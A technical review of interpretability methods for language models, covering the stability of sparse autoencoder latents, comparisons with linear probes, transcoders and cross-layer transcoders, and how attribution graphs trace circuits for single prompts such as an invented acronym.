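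In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked at which latents fail to reappear. They trained 96 Top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. By a looser test that also uses only decoder directions, a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing unstable latents did less damage to reconstruction and prediction than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable latents were removed. Unstable latents also tended to detect surface details. Automatic descriptions of them mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable latents.

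Together, however, the unstable latents occupied much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space in every run, so they were not noise. The SAEs seem to have found the same region but divided it differently. This result supports describing the region as a whole more than it supports treating each latent as a part.

The latents an SAE learns also depend on its training data. Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's test to compare SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B shared 2% of latents with the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although their reconstruction was already close to the reference's. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another researcher would find the same parts. Some matches that failed the strict test were poor. In one pair of ReLU SAEs, a latent for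 medical words was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares several training choices and finds that changing the dataset altered the latents more than changing the seed did.

### When one feature is a sum of others

Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of the open-problems paper, argues that dictionaries could fail even if training worked perfectly, because a network might use features that no single dictionary can contain together.

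1. A network represents a thousand animals within a fifty-dimensional space, whose directions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. The "elephant" direction is a weighted sum of these attribute directions.
2. Some circuits read along "elephant", for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read along "size", which the network also uses for houses and economies. Both are therefore features of the network.
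3. The activation for an elephant equals the "elephant" direction at full strength. It also equals the full weighted sum of attributes. A reconstruction that adds both is twice as long as it should be.
4. Halving every strength fixes the length, but then no latent has the value that the circuits actually use.

For example, suppose there are only two attributes, "size" and "greyness", with perpendicular unit directions, and that "elephant" is 0.8 of "size" plus 0.6 of "greyness".

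| Latents active for an elephant | Inputs to a circuit reading "elephant" | Inputs to a circuit reading "size" |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant 1 | Elephant 1 | Elephant 0.8 |
| Size 0.8, greyness 0.6 | Size 0.64, greyness 0.36 | Size 0.8 |
| Elephant 0.5, size 0.4, greyness 0.3 | Elephant 0.5, size 0.32, greyness 0.18 | Elephant 0.4, size 0.4 |

The animal dictionary looks simple here because there is just one animal. With a thousand animals, the circuit for "size" has a thousand connections, while in an attribute dictionary the circuit for each fact about elephants has fifty connections. The mixed dictionary complicates both circuits. SAE training would favour the animal dictionary because it has the fewest active latents and the smallest sparsity penalty.

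One commenter objected that the network in this scheme has no real concept of an elephant, because it could not tell a small, furry, pink elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. To do so, the commenter argued, it would need a separate label direction for each animal, and then an ordinary dictionary of labels and attributes would work. Bushnaq replied that one may call the attributes basic, but circuits that read "elephant" would still be very hard to recognise in a graph made of attributes. Who is right depends on whether real networks give such concepts their own labels, which a thought experiment can't show.

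There is some evidence that latents are often sums of several pieces. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction, which accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions. This fits Bushnaq's picture, but Leask and colleagues did not test whether GPT-2 uses the pieces.

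*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues more broadly that splitting up activations probably gives features that explain the activations' statistics rather than those the model computes with. In the comments, the reply to one critic conceded that the argument was not conclusive.

A practical answer to splitting is to group the latents. If "size" has split into many narrow latents, one can add up their contributions to a later latent and treat the group as one part. Bhalla and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, statistics on which latents fire together separated the latents for colours, days and temperatures, but comparing decoder directions did not. Grouping also fits Gerasimov and colleagues' result that a region can be stable when its latents are not. But grouping works best when each latent belongs to only one group. Bushnaq's elephant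 belongs to the "size" group with one weight and to the "greyness" group with another, so the right grouping depends on which circuit uses it.

### Comparisons with probes and random directions

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one chosen property along one direction. Chess allows a clean comparison between SAEs and probes because the correct answers are known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned to predict chess moves. The SAEs' latents scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, against 0.98 for probes. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 at classifying each property with single latents, and probes again scored 0.98. On a transformer with random weights, the two SAE scores were 0.01 and 0.11. The SAEs had therefore found structure that came from learning chess, but they missed or blurred much of what the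 network represented.

Results on language models were more discouraging. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, particularly kinds of request absent from the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes built on SAE latents under conditions that might have favoured SAEs, including scarce data, rare classes, wrong labels and shifted test data. The probes did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression in every condition. Wu and colleagues compared detectors for 500 concepts, and several supervised methods beat SAE latents.

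These are strong reasons to use a probe when one already knows what to look for, but they are weaker evidence about how well sparse autoencoders find a network's parts. A probe finds one direction for a property that someone chose, and does not list what else the network represents. Harmful intent may well be a combination of many features, in which case no small set of latents should match it. These tests also do not measure whether latents at different layers connect sparsely. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, partly for studying circuits, though McDougall and colleagues wrote that they were less excited about research into new SAE designs.

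Korznikov and colleagues' experiments test more directly whether latents match features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a Top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only three features while still explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems likely in language, Top-k recovered 43% and the other three designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance. The important result is that an SAE can explain most of the variance while recovering few of the features. The percentages may not carry over to text, because the artificial features were independent of one another and features in text are not.

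They also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping every decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. One such SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for an unrestricted one. The score measures how well a language model can predict, from a description of a latent, which texts activate it. On a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing its language, restricted SAEs matched or beat ordinary ones. The restriction still leaves room to learn, because a vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another, useful direction. With completely fixed random directions, explained variance dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.60, but the best single latent for detecting a concept was as accurate as in a trained SAE, at 0.70. Among tens of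 thousands of latents, some will fit a concept by chance.

The standard measurements also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests, and recommended abandoning two of its measures. On artificial data, a dictionary of the true features, with exactly correct strengths, scored lower on one of these measures than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The other measures were noisier than researchers had assumed, and even the most reliable were poor at distinguishing variants of the same design. Many small reported improvements between SAEs may therefore mean little.

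Trained directions do matter when a test targets a known computation. Makelov and colleagues used the sentences about two people, for which earlier work had identified the properties that GPT-2 small uses. They tested whether editing a few latents could have the same effect as swapping in the activation from a sentence with a different answer. SAEs with fixed random decoders did much worse than SAEs with trained decoders. SAEs trained on sentences of this kind did almost as well as a dictionary built by hand from the known properties. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, though the group had also put less effort into tuning them.

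## How do transcoders replace a layer's computation?

SAE latents describe a network's activations at one place. To rebuild the computation, researchers also need to know how the latents at one place produce the latents at the next, and an MLP block usually lies in between. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and SAE directions tend to be mixtures of very many neurons. One latent therefore affects another through thousands of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function.

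An example with two neurons shows why this is awkward. Suppose each unit of activation in a latent for Polish surnames adds 2 to the input of neuron A and 1 to the input of neuron B, and a latent after the block reads A's output with weight 1 and B's with weight −2. If other latents have already pushed both neurons above zero, the surname latent has no net effect on the later latent, because 2 and −2 cancel. If only A is above zero, each unit adds 2 to the later latent's input, and if only B is, each unit subtracts 2. The strength of the link between the two latents can therefore be 0, 2 or −2, depending on the rest of the text.

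*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) also uses Polish surnames to explain the difficulty. An experiment on one prompt may show that the surname latent helps activate a later one. But we can't tell from that experiment whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the surname latent would have any effect on a different prompt. Averaging over many prompts gives a general answer but hides what happened on each one.

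They got around this by replacing the MLP with a *transcoder*, an idea that two other groups had suggested but not explored. A transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1 .$$

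A transcoder is almost the same as an SAE, except that its target is the MLP block's output, while an SAE's target is its own input. It is another MLP, with many more hidden units than the original but only a few active at a time. Because it computes the block's output directly from the block's input, we can describe the computation without referring to the original neurons.

### Virtual weights

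With transcoders, the link between two latents splits into a part that depends on the text and a part that does not. Suppose latent $i$ in one layer has decoder vector $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later layer has encoder vector $e_j$.

1. Before its ReLU, latent $j$ has the value $e_j \cdot x' + b_j$, where $x'$ is the residual stream at the later layer.
2. The stream is a sum of everything that earlier blocks wrote, so the earlier MLP's share of this value is $e_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x)$.
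3. If the transcoder is accurate, $\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i$, plus a constant bias.
4. The share is therefore about $\sum_i z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$, and latent $i$ contributes

$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{set by the input}} \; \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}} .$$

The dot product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the *virtual weight* from latent $i$ to latent $j$. If it is 0.5, latent $i$ adds 2 to latent $j$'s input when $i$'s activation is 4, and nothing when $i$ is inactive. Dunefsky and colleagues' derivation leaves out normalisation, which multiplies every contribution by a factor that differs from token to token.

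The formula covers only the direct path through the residual stream at one token. Information can also reach latent $j$ from another token through an attention head, whose attention weights depend on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues treat these weights as constants for a given prompt, so these paths are linear too.

The dot product of a latent's encoder vector with each token's embedding likewise shows which tokens would activate the latent directly. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it presumably detects Eastern European surnames.

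To test how much one can learn this way, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what randomly chosen latents do without reading any text that activates them. They could see only which latents were active at which positions. For one latent in the ninth layer, they found contributions from a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the latent detects semicolons in citations, and texts like "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" did activate it most. The surname contribution came through an intermediate latent, whose largest virtual weights came from a latent for Eastern European surnames and another for English ones. They could therefore tell from the weights alone that English surnames play a role, which an experiment on one prompt leaves open.

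First-layer latents often respond to a single token, so knowing which ones are active on a prompt is nearly enough to work out its text. In most of the case studies, the group therefore made a rule not to look at first-layer activations.

Dunefsky and colleagues also studied a known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had traced much of this behaviour to one MLP. They switched off all but a few of the MLP's neurons, or all but a few of its transcoder's latents. With fewer than 24 units left on, latents preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th latent, which raised the scores of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original MLP, although a handful of latents recovered most of its performance.

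### Comparisons with SAEs

Computing an MLP's output from its input, as a transcoder must, is harder than reconstructing that output, as an SAE does. One might therefore expect a transcoder to be less accurate or harder to interpret than an SAE.

In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents from Pythia-410M interpretable, against 38 of 50 latents from an SAE trained on the MLP's input. These samples are too small to show that either is more interpretable. Sixteen of the interpretable SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token whatever its context, compared with six of the transcoder's. On GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders raised the model's loss no more than SAEs with the same number of active latents. However, the group tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

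The accuracy result didn't hold up in a newer model. Lieberum, Varma and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, found that transcoders raised the loss of Gemma 2 2B more than SAEs did at equal sparsity. One possible explanation is that Gemma's MLPs are *gated*, as in most recent language models. A neuron in a gated MLP reads the input along two directions and multiplies the results:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x),$$

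where $\sigma$ is a smooth function that resembles a ReLU. When both readings are large, doubling $x$ roughly quadruples the neuron's activation. A transcoder latent only about doubles, so it may take several latents to imitate one such neuron. Lieberum and colleagues listed other explanations as well: JumpReLU might help SAEs more than transcoders, other training details might differ, or one of the two implementations might contain a mistake.

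Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, blamed a more general limitation. While a given set of $k$ latents is active, a transcoder is a linear map whose output can vary in at most $k$ directions, whereas the MLP's output can vary in many more. They added a direct linear path from input to output and called the result a *skip transcoder*:

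$$f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The skip matrix can handle whatever part of the MLP is roughly linear, leaving the latents to represent the rest. This is how much each kind of dictionary raised the model's loss:

| Model | Active latents | SAE on MLP output | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
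| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders did best every time, including on Llama and Gemma, which have gated MLPs. Plain transcoders did worse than SAEs even on Pythia-160M, whose MLPs are not gated, so gating can't fully explain why they did worse. The plain transcoder with 64 active latents also did worse than the one with 32, which suggests some of these numbers are noisy.

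Latents from both kinds of transcoder were easier to describe than SAE latents. In one test, a language model was given a description of a latent and 100 texts, half of which activated it, and had to classify each text. On Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, it was right 70% of the time for SAEs, 79% for transcoders and 81% for skip transcoders. Some of this advantage may come from the difference in inputs, since these SAEs read the MLP's output and the transcoders read its input. When Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on the same input, they found almost no difference. Transcoders also showed about as much feature absorption as SAEs.

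Paulo and colleagues concluded that researchers should switch from SAEs on MLP outputs to skip transcoders. For circuits, the skip matrix has a drawback that these scores don't measure. Because it is linear, the weights still fix the links between latents, but it is dense and nobody has interpreted it. A latent can now reach a later one through the skip matrix of every layer in between, which works against the goal of few connections.

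### Latents that span several layers

Transcoders trained separately at each layer can also represent the same feature many times. Suppose two features are present in the residual stream across five layers, and the network combines them into a third, which is present in the last three. Separate dictionaries need $2 \times 5 + 3 = 13$ latents to represent these features, and most of the links between the latents only connect the same feature across layers. If latents could span layers, three would be enough.

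Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced *crosscoders* in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder has one set of latents that reads from several layers and reconstructs all of them. It treats directions in different layers as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs, and the group found that a feature's direction often changes from layer to layer. Crosscoders can also help when a network spreads one step of computation over two layers, which is possible because neighbouring blocks read nearly the same residual stream and can work almost in parallel.

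On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder described the activations of the whole network with far fewer active latents than separate SAEs did. However, the crosscoder took about twice as much computation to train to the same loss as the SAEs. This loss counts a latent once for each layer it writes to.

The basic crosscoder is no use for tracing causes, because a latent may depend on a layer later than one it writes to. The *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) fixes this by letting each latent read at only one layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version that most later work follows. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream that layer $\ell$'s MLP reads, the latents at that layer are

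$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big),$$

and the prediction for the MLP's output $y^\ell$ adds up contributions from the latents at that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

A latent thus has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for each layer it can write to. Their 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 layers, so the CLT needs 17 encoder matrices and $17 \times 18 / 2 = 153$ decoder matrices, where separate transcoders would need 17 of each. All of them train together on one loss:

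$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big).$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is the concatenation of latent $i$'s decoder vectors, and $c$ is a constant. Multiplying the latent's activation by the length of this vector serves the same purpose as unit-length decoder columns in an SAE. The tanh function is nearly linear for small inputs but levels off at 1, so strengthening an already strongly active latent adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore behaves roughly like a count of active latents and causes less shrinkage than the L1 penalty.

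Joint training removes the repetition. If a latent at layer 3 already supplies what the MLPs at layers 4 and 5 output for the same feature, more latents at those layers would add to the sparsity penalty without improving the reconstruction.

Ameisen and colleagues argue that such repetition should be common, because in many models the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth. Normalisation divides by the stream's size, so anything written early fades unless later layers write it again. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen, separate transcoders gave a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen latents, which the CLT collapsed into latents at layer 1. In graphs for a single prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. But if the original model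 does pass the information along step by step, the shorter path leaves out steps the model takes.

The virtual weight between two CLT latents has to include everything the earlier one writes before the later one reads. For a source latent $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and a target $t$ at layer $\ell_t$,

$$V_{st} = \Big( \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell} \Big) \cdot e_t ,$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes to layer $\ell$. A latent at layer 3 reaches one at layer 6 through what it writes at layers 3, 4 and 5.

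With ten million latents, there are tens of trillions of these weights, and hardly any are exactly zero because all the latents share one residual stream. Many large ones are *interference weights*, which have no effect because the two latents are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues checked a sample of latents on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected latents that were never active on the same token. Some of these pairs may be active together too rarely to appear in the sample.

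One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the source is active when the target is:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st} .$$

For a latent that promotes the names of games, this removed many unrelated connections from the top of the list. But it also moved some tiny weights near the top because the latents they connected were often active together. It also misses inhibition, since a latent that reliably switches another off is never active alongside it. Virtual weights therefore don't give a sparse wiring diagram by themselves.

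### Replacing every MLP at once

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million latents on the 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token across all layers. The error for Haiku was 21.7%, with 235 latents active per token.

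Replacing every MLP with the CLT gives a *replacement model*. Attention and normalisation work as before, but the latents at each layer take their input from a residual stream that includes the CLT's errors from earlier layers. These errors can build up from layer to layer, so this is a much stricter test than replacing one layer at a time.

The group tested the replacement model on random snippets from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. To avoid trivial continuations, they kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, such as "coupled" after "the optical fiber 104 is optically". With the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top choice matched the original's about half the time. Smaller CLTs and separate transcoders matched it less often.

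The original model was right on every token in this set, so the replacement got about half of them wrong. The match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. A 50% match is impressive for a model with no original MLPs left, but the replacement is nowhere near accurate enough to substitute for the network. When researchers study a single prompt, as with attribution graphs, they add the missing errors back in.

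The group also tried setting all but the strongest of the original neurons to zero, which worked much worse than either kind of transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, got the same result on Gemma 3 4B until they trained a single linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons reproduced the model's predicted probabilities better than transcoders did, but their reconstruction error was still considerably higher. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because they trained the correction partly to match those probabilities, whereas transcoders usually train on reconstruction alone. Even so, the result suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct makes little difference to the model's output. The paper also finds that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons.

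### Open dictionaries and tools

A CLT can be far larger than the model it describes. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions, a CLT with two million latents has about 67 billion parameters, some 25 times as many as the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training it would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a data-centre GPU, which an academic group can afford. They estimated about 3,800 hours for a Gemma 2 9B CLT with five million latents and more training text.

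The largest open release, Gemma Scope 2, reflects these resource demands. It includes transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, with and without skip connections, but CLTs only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Those CLTs have at most 512,000 latents. To save training time, McDougall and colleagues initialized each CLT from dictionaries they had already trained on single layers. Joining these dictionaries together would have included the same concept many times, so whenever they picked a latent, they excluded the later latents most similar to it. They measured similarity by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector, which is the virtual weight between them.

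People outside the large companies have also built tools for training CLTs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library that trains them and builds attribution graphs. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Curt Tigges released earlier libraries. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses CLTs to study how language models represent different languages. Open CLTs also exist for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

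The design also works outside language. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Averaged over layers, the CLTs explained 85 to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Replacing the MLPs best preserved CLIP's ability to classify images when done in the later layers, or only for the token that summarises the whole image.

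## How are the parts joined into a circuit for one prompt?

Virtual weights connect almost every latent to every other, but most of these don't matter on a given prompt, because an inactive latent contributes nothing. A ten-token prompt might activate about a thousand latents out of ten million. Researchers therefore usually draw a circuit for one prompt or one narrow task, then test it by changing some latents and checking how the model's output changes.

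### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, drew such circuits with SAE latents. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Then they rewrote each activation $x$ inside the running model as

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \varepsilon ,$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a bias and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The two sides are equal, so the model behaves exactly as before. But each latent is now a separate quantity that a researcher can change, and so is the error, which gets its own node in the circuit.

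Their main tests concerned agreement between subjects and verbs. Let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A latent matters for agreement if $m$ changes when the model reads "The teacher" but this one latent takes the value it would have had for "The teachers". Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every latent, so the group estimated it from the gradient:

$$\nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{teachers}} - a_{\text{teacher}}).$$

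Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all latents at once. But a gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can miss an effect that appears only when the change is large. The estimates were mostly good but too low in the earliest layers, so the group used gradients from ten points between the two values. They kept the latents and error nodes whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold, and selected edges in a similar way.

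To check a circuit, researchers set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. They left the earliest layers intact because latents there respond to particular words that might not appear in the test sentences. The resulting faithfulness score is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with every node averaged, and 1 if it does as well as the full model. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

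This comparison makes the latents look better than they are, because an error node is an entire vector that nobody can interpret. The errors contained 1 to 15% of the variance. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited the performance of even large circuits, though removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The circuits therefore relied heavily on information that the SAEs did not capture.

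The circuits that people read were also much less faithful. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like does", the group raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to label by hand. The resulting 86-node circuit reproduced only about a fifth of the model's performance (a faithfulness of 0.21), but it gives a sensible account of how the model might choose the verb form. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the boundaries of the relative clause. Attention then moves the subject's number to the end of the clause, where later latents promote the matching verb form.

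An incomplete circuit can still be useful. The group trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it mostly learned to detect gender. They found a circuit of 67 latents, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and switched those off. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at identifying professions rose from 62% to 88%, and the agreement between its predictions and gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance. They couldn't do the same with neurons, because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

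### The local replacement model

The edges in these circuits are estimates because one SAE latent affects another through MLPs and normalisation, which are nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues instead build a simpler model for each prompt and find the exact edges in that model. They call the result an attribution graph.

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record the latents' activations, each MLP's output, every attention weight and every normalisation scale.
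2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder reconstruction plus an error term, which is the MLP's recorded output minus the reconstruction.
3. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values.
4. For each active latent and each likely next token, compute how much every earlier node contributes to it.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

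The first three steps produce the *local replacement model*, whose activations and output exactly match the original model's on this prompt. They generally won't match on other prompts, because the error terms and frozen values are specific to this one.

The graph's nodes are token embeddings, active latents, error nodes and possible next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node ends there.

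### How the edges add up

Freezing makes the rest of the calculation simple. Attention is now a weighted sum with fixed weights, and normalisation divides by a fixed number. The only nonlinear step left is the one inside each latent, which compares its input with a threshold. Up to that point, everything a latent receives is a sum of what earlier nodes wrote, multiplied by constants. Leaving aside fixed biases, latent $t$ therefore has the input

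$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier latent $s$ and $A_{s \to t}$ is the edge between them. For the direct path through the residual stream, $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight divided by the frozen normalisation scale. Other paths go through attention heads, which multiply by further constants, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the paths. Embeddings and error nodes contribute in the same way, with their own vectors in place of a latent's activation times its decoder vector.

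Suppose an earlier latent has the decoder vector $(1, 1)$ and an activation of 2, the later latent has the encoder vector $(0.5, 0.25)$, and the frozen scale is 2. The virtual weight is $1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. Dividing by the scale gives 0.375, and multiplying by the activation gives an edge of 0.75. If the token embedding contributes 0.4 and an error node contributes −0.1, the total is

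$$0.75 + 0.4 - 0.1 = 1.05 .$$

The later latent has a threshold of 1, so it activates. The total would have been 0.3 if the earlier latent had been inactive and 0.65 without the embedding, so in either case the later latent would have stayed off. An edge measures a node's share of a latent's input, which can be quite different from the effect of removing that node. The shares add up exactly only before the threshold is applied, so researchers decompose a latent's input rather than its activation.

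In their paper on *circuit-tracer*, an open library for making these graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain that one backward pass can find all the edges into a node. The pass treats the frozen quantities and the MLP outputs as constants. The edges are exact for the local replacement model, but they omit any effect a latent has by changing the normalisation scale or where the model attends.

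The same construction also works on models that generate images by removing noise in many steps (*DifFRACT*, 2026). There, each graph explains one latent at one position and one step, so it covers only a tiny part of how the model makes an image.

### Why an exact match proves little

The local replacement model matches the original because its error terms add back whatever the transcoder misses. It would match just as well if the transcoder always output zero. The error nodes would then carry the whole output of every MLP, and the graph would show nothing about what the MLPs do.

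Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. For example, the curve $x^2$ and the line $2x - 1$ both equal 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 3$ the curve is at 9 and the line is at 5. Similarly, the original model and its local replacement could agree on every activation for a prompt but respond differently when a researcher changes one of those activations.

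*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats a graph as a hypothesis that becomes a finding only when someone intervenes on the model. Some doubt remains even then, because the experimenter observes the original model's output but changes latents that belong to the transcoder.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each one influences the output along all possible paths. They take the absolute value of every edge, then scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example above, the edges of 0.75, 0.4 and −0.1 become 0.6, 0.32 and 0.08. If the later latent supplies half of the input to an output token, the earlier latent's influence along this path is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. With all the scaled edges in a matrix $A$, the total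 over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

By default, pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence on the output, then keeps the edges that account for 98% of the influence remaining in the graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

The cost is a drop of about 20% in *completeness*, a score for how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph. Inputs from error nodes and pruned nodes count against it. The trade-off is visible in graphs for one prompt, about another invented organisation:

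| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group latents that play the same role on the prompt into *supernodes*. For example, they can treat three latents that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts as a unit if the model uses only the word's first letter. Ameisen and colleagues grouped latents by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way for language models to label and group the nodes. The method produced useful annotations on 15 reference graphs for a single model, although it ignored where each latent was and how the latents were connected.

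### An invented acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model presumably had to construct the acronym instead of recalling it.

The graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, latents for the word activate latents that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say D\_" or "say \_A". These feed into a set of latents that promotes "DAG". Other latents detect that the text is in an acronym and that an N has already appeared. The word "National" has very little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, an effect the graph can't show.

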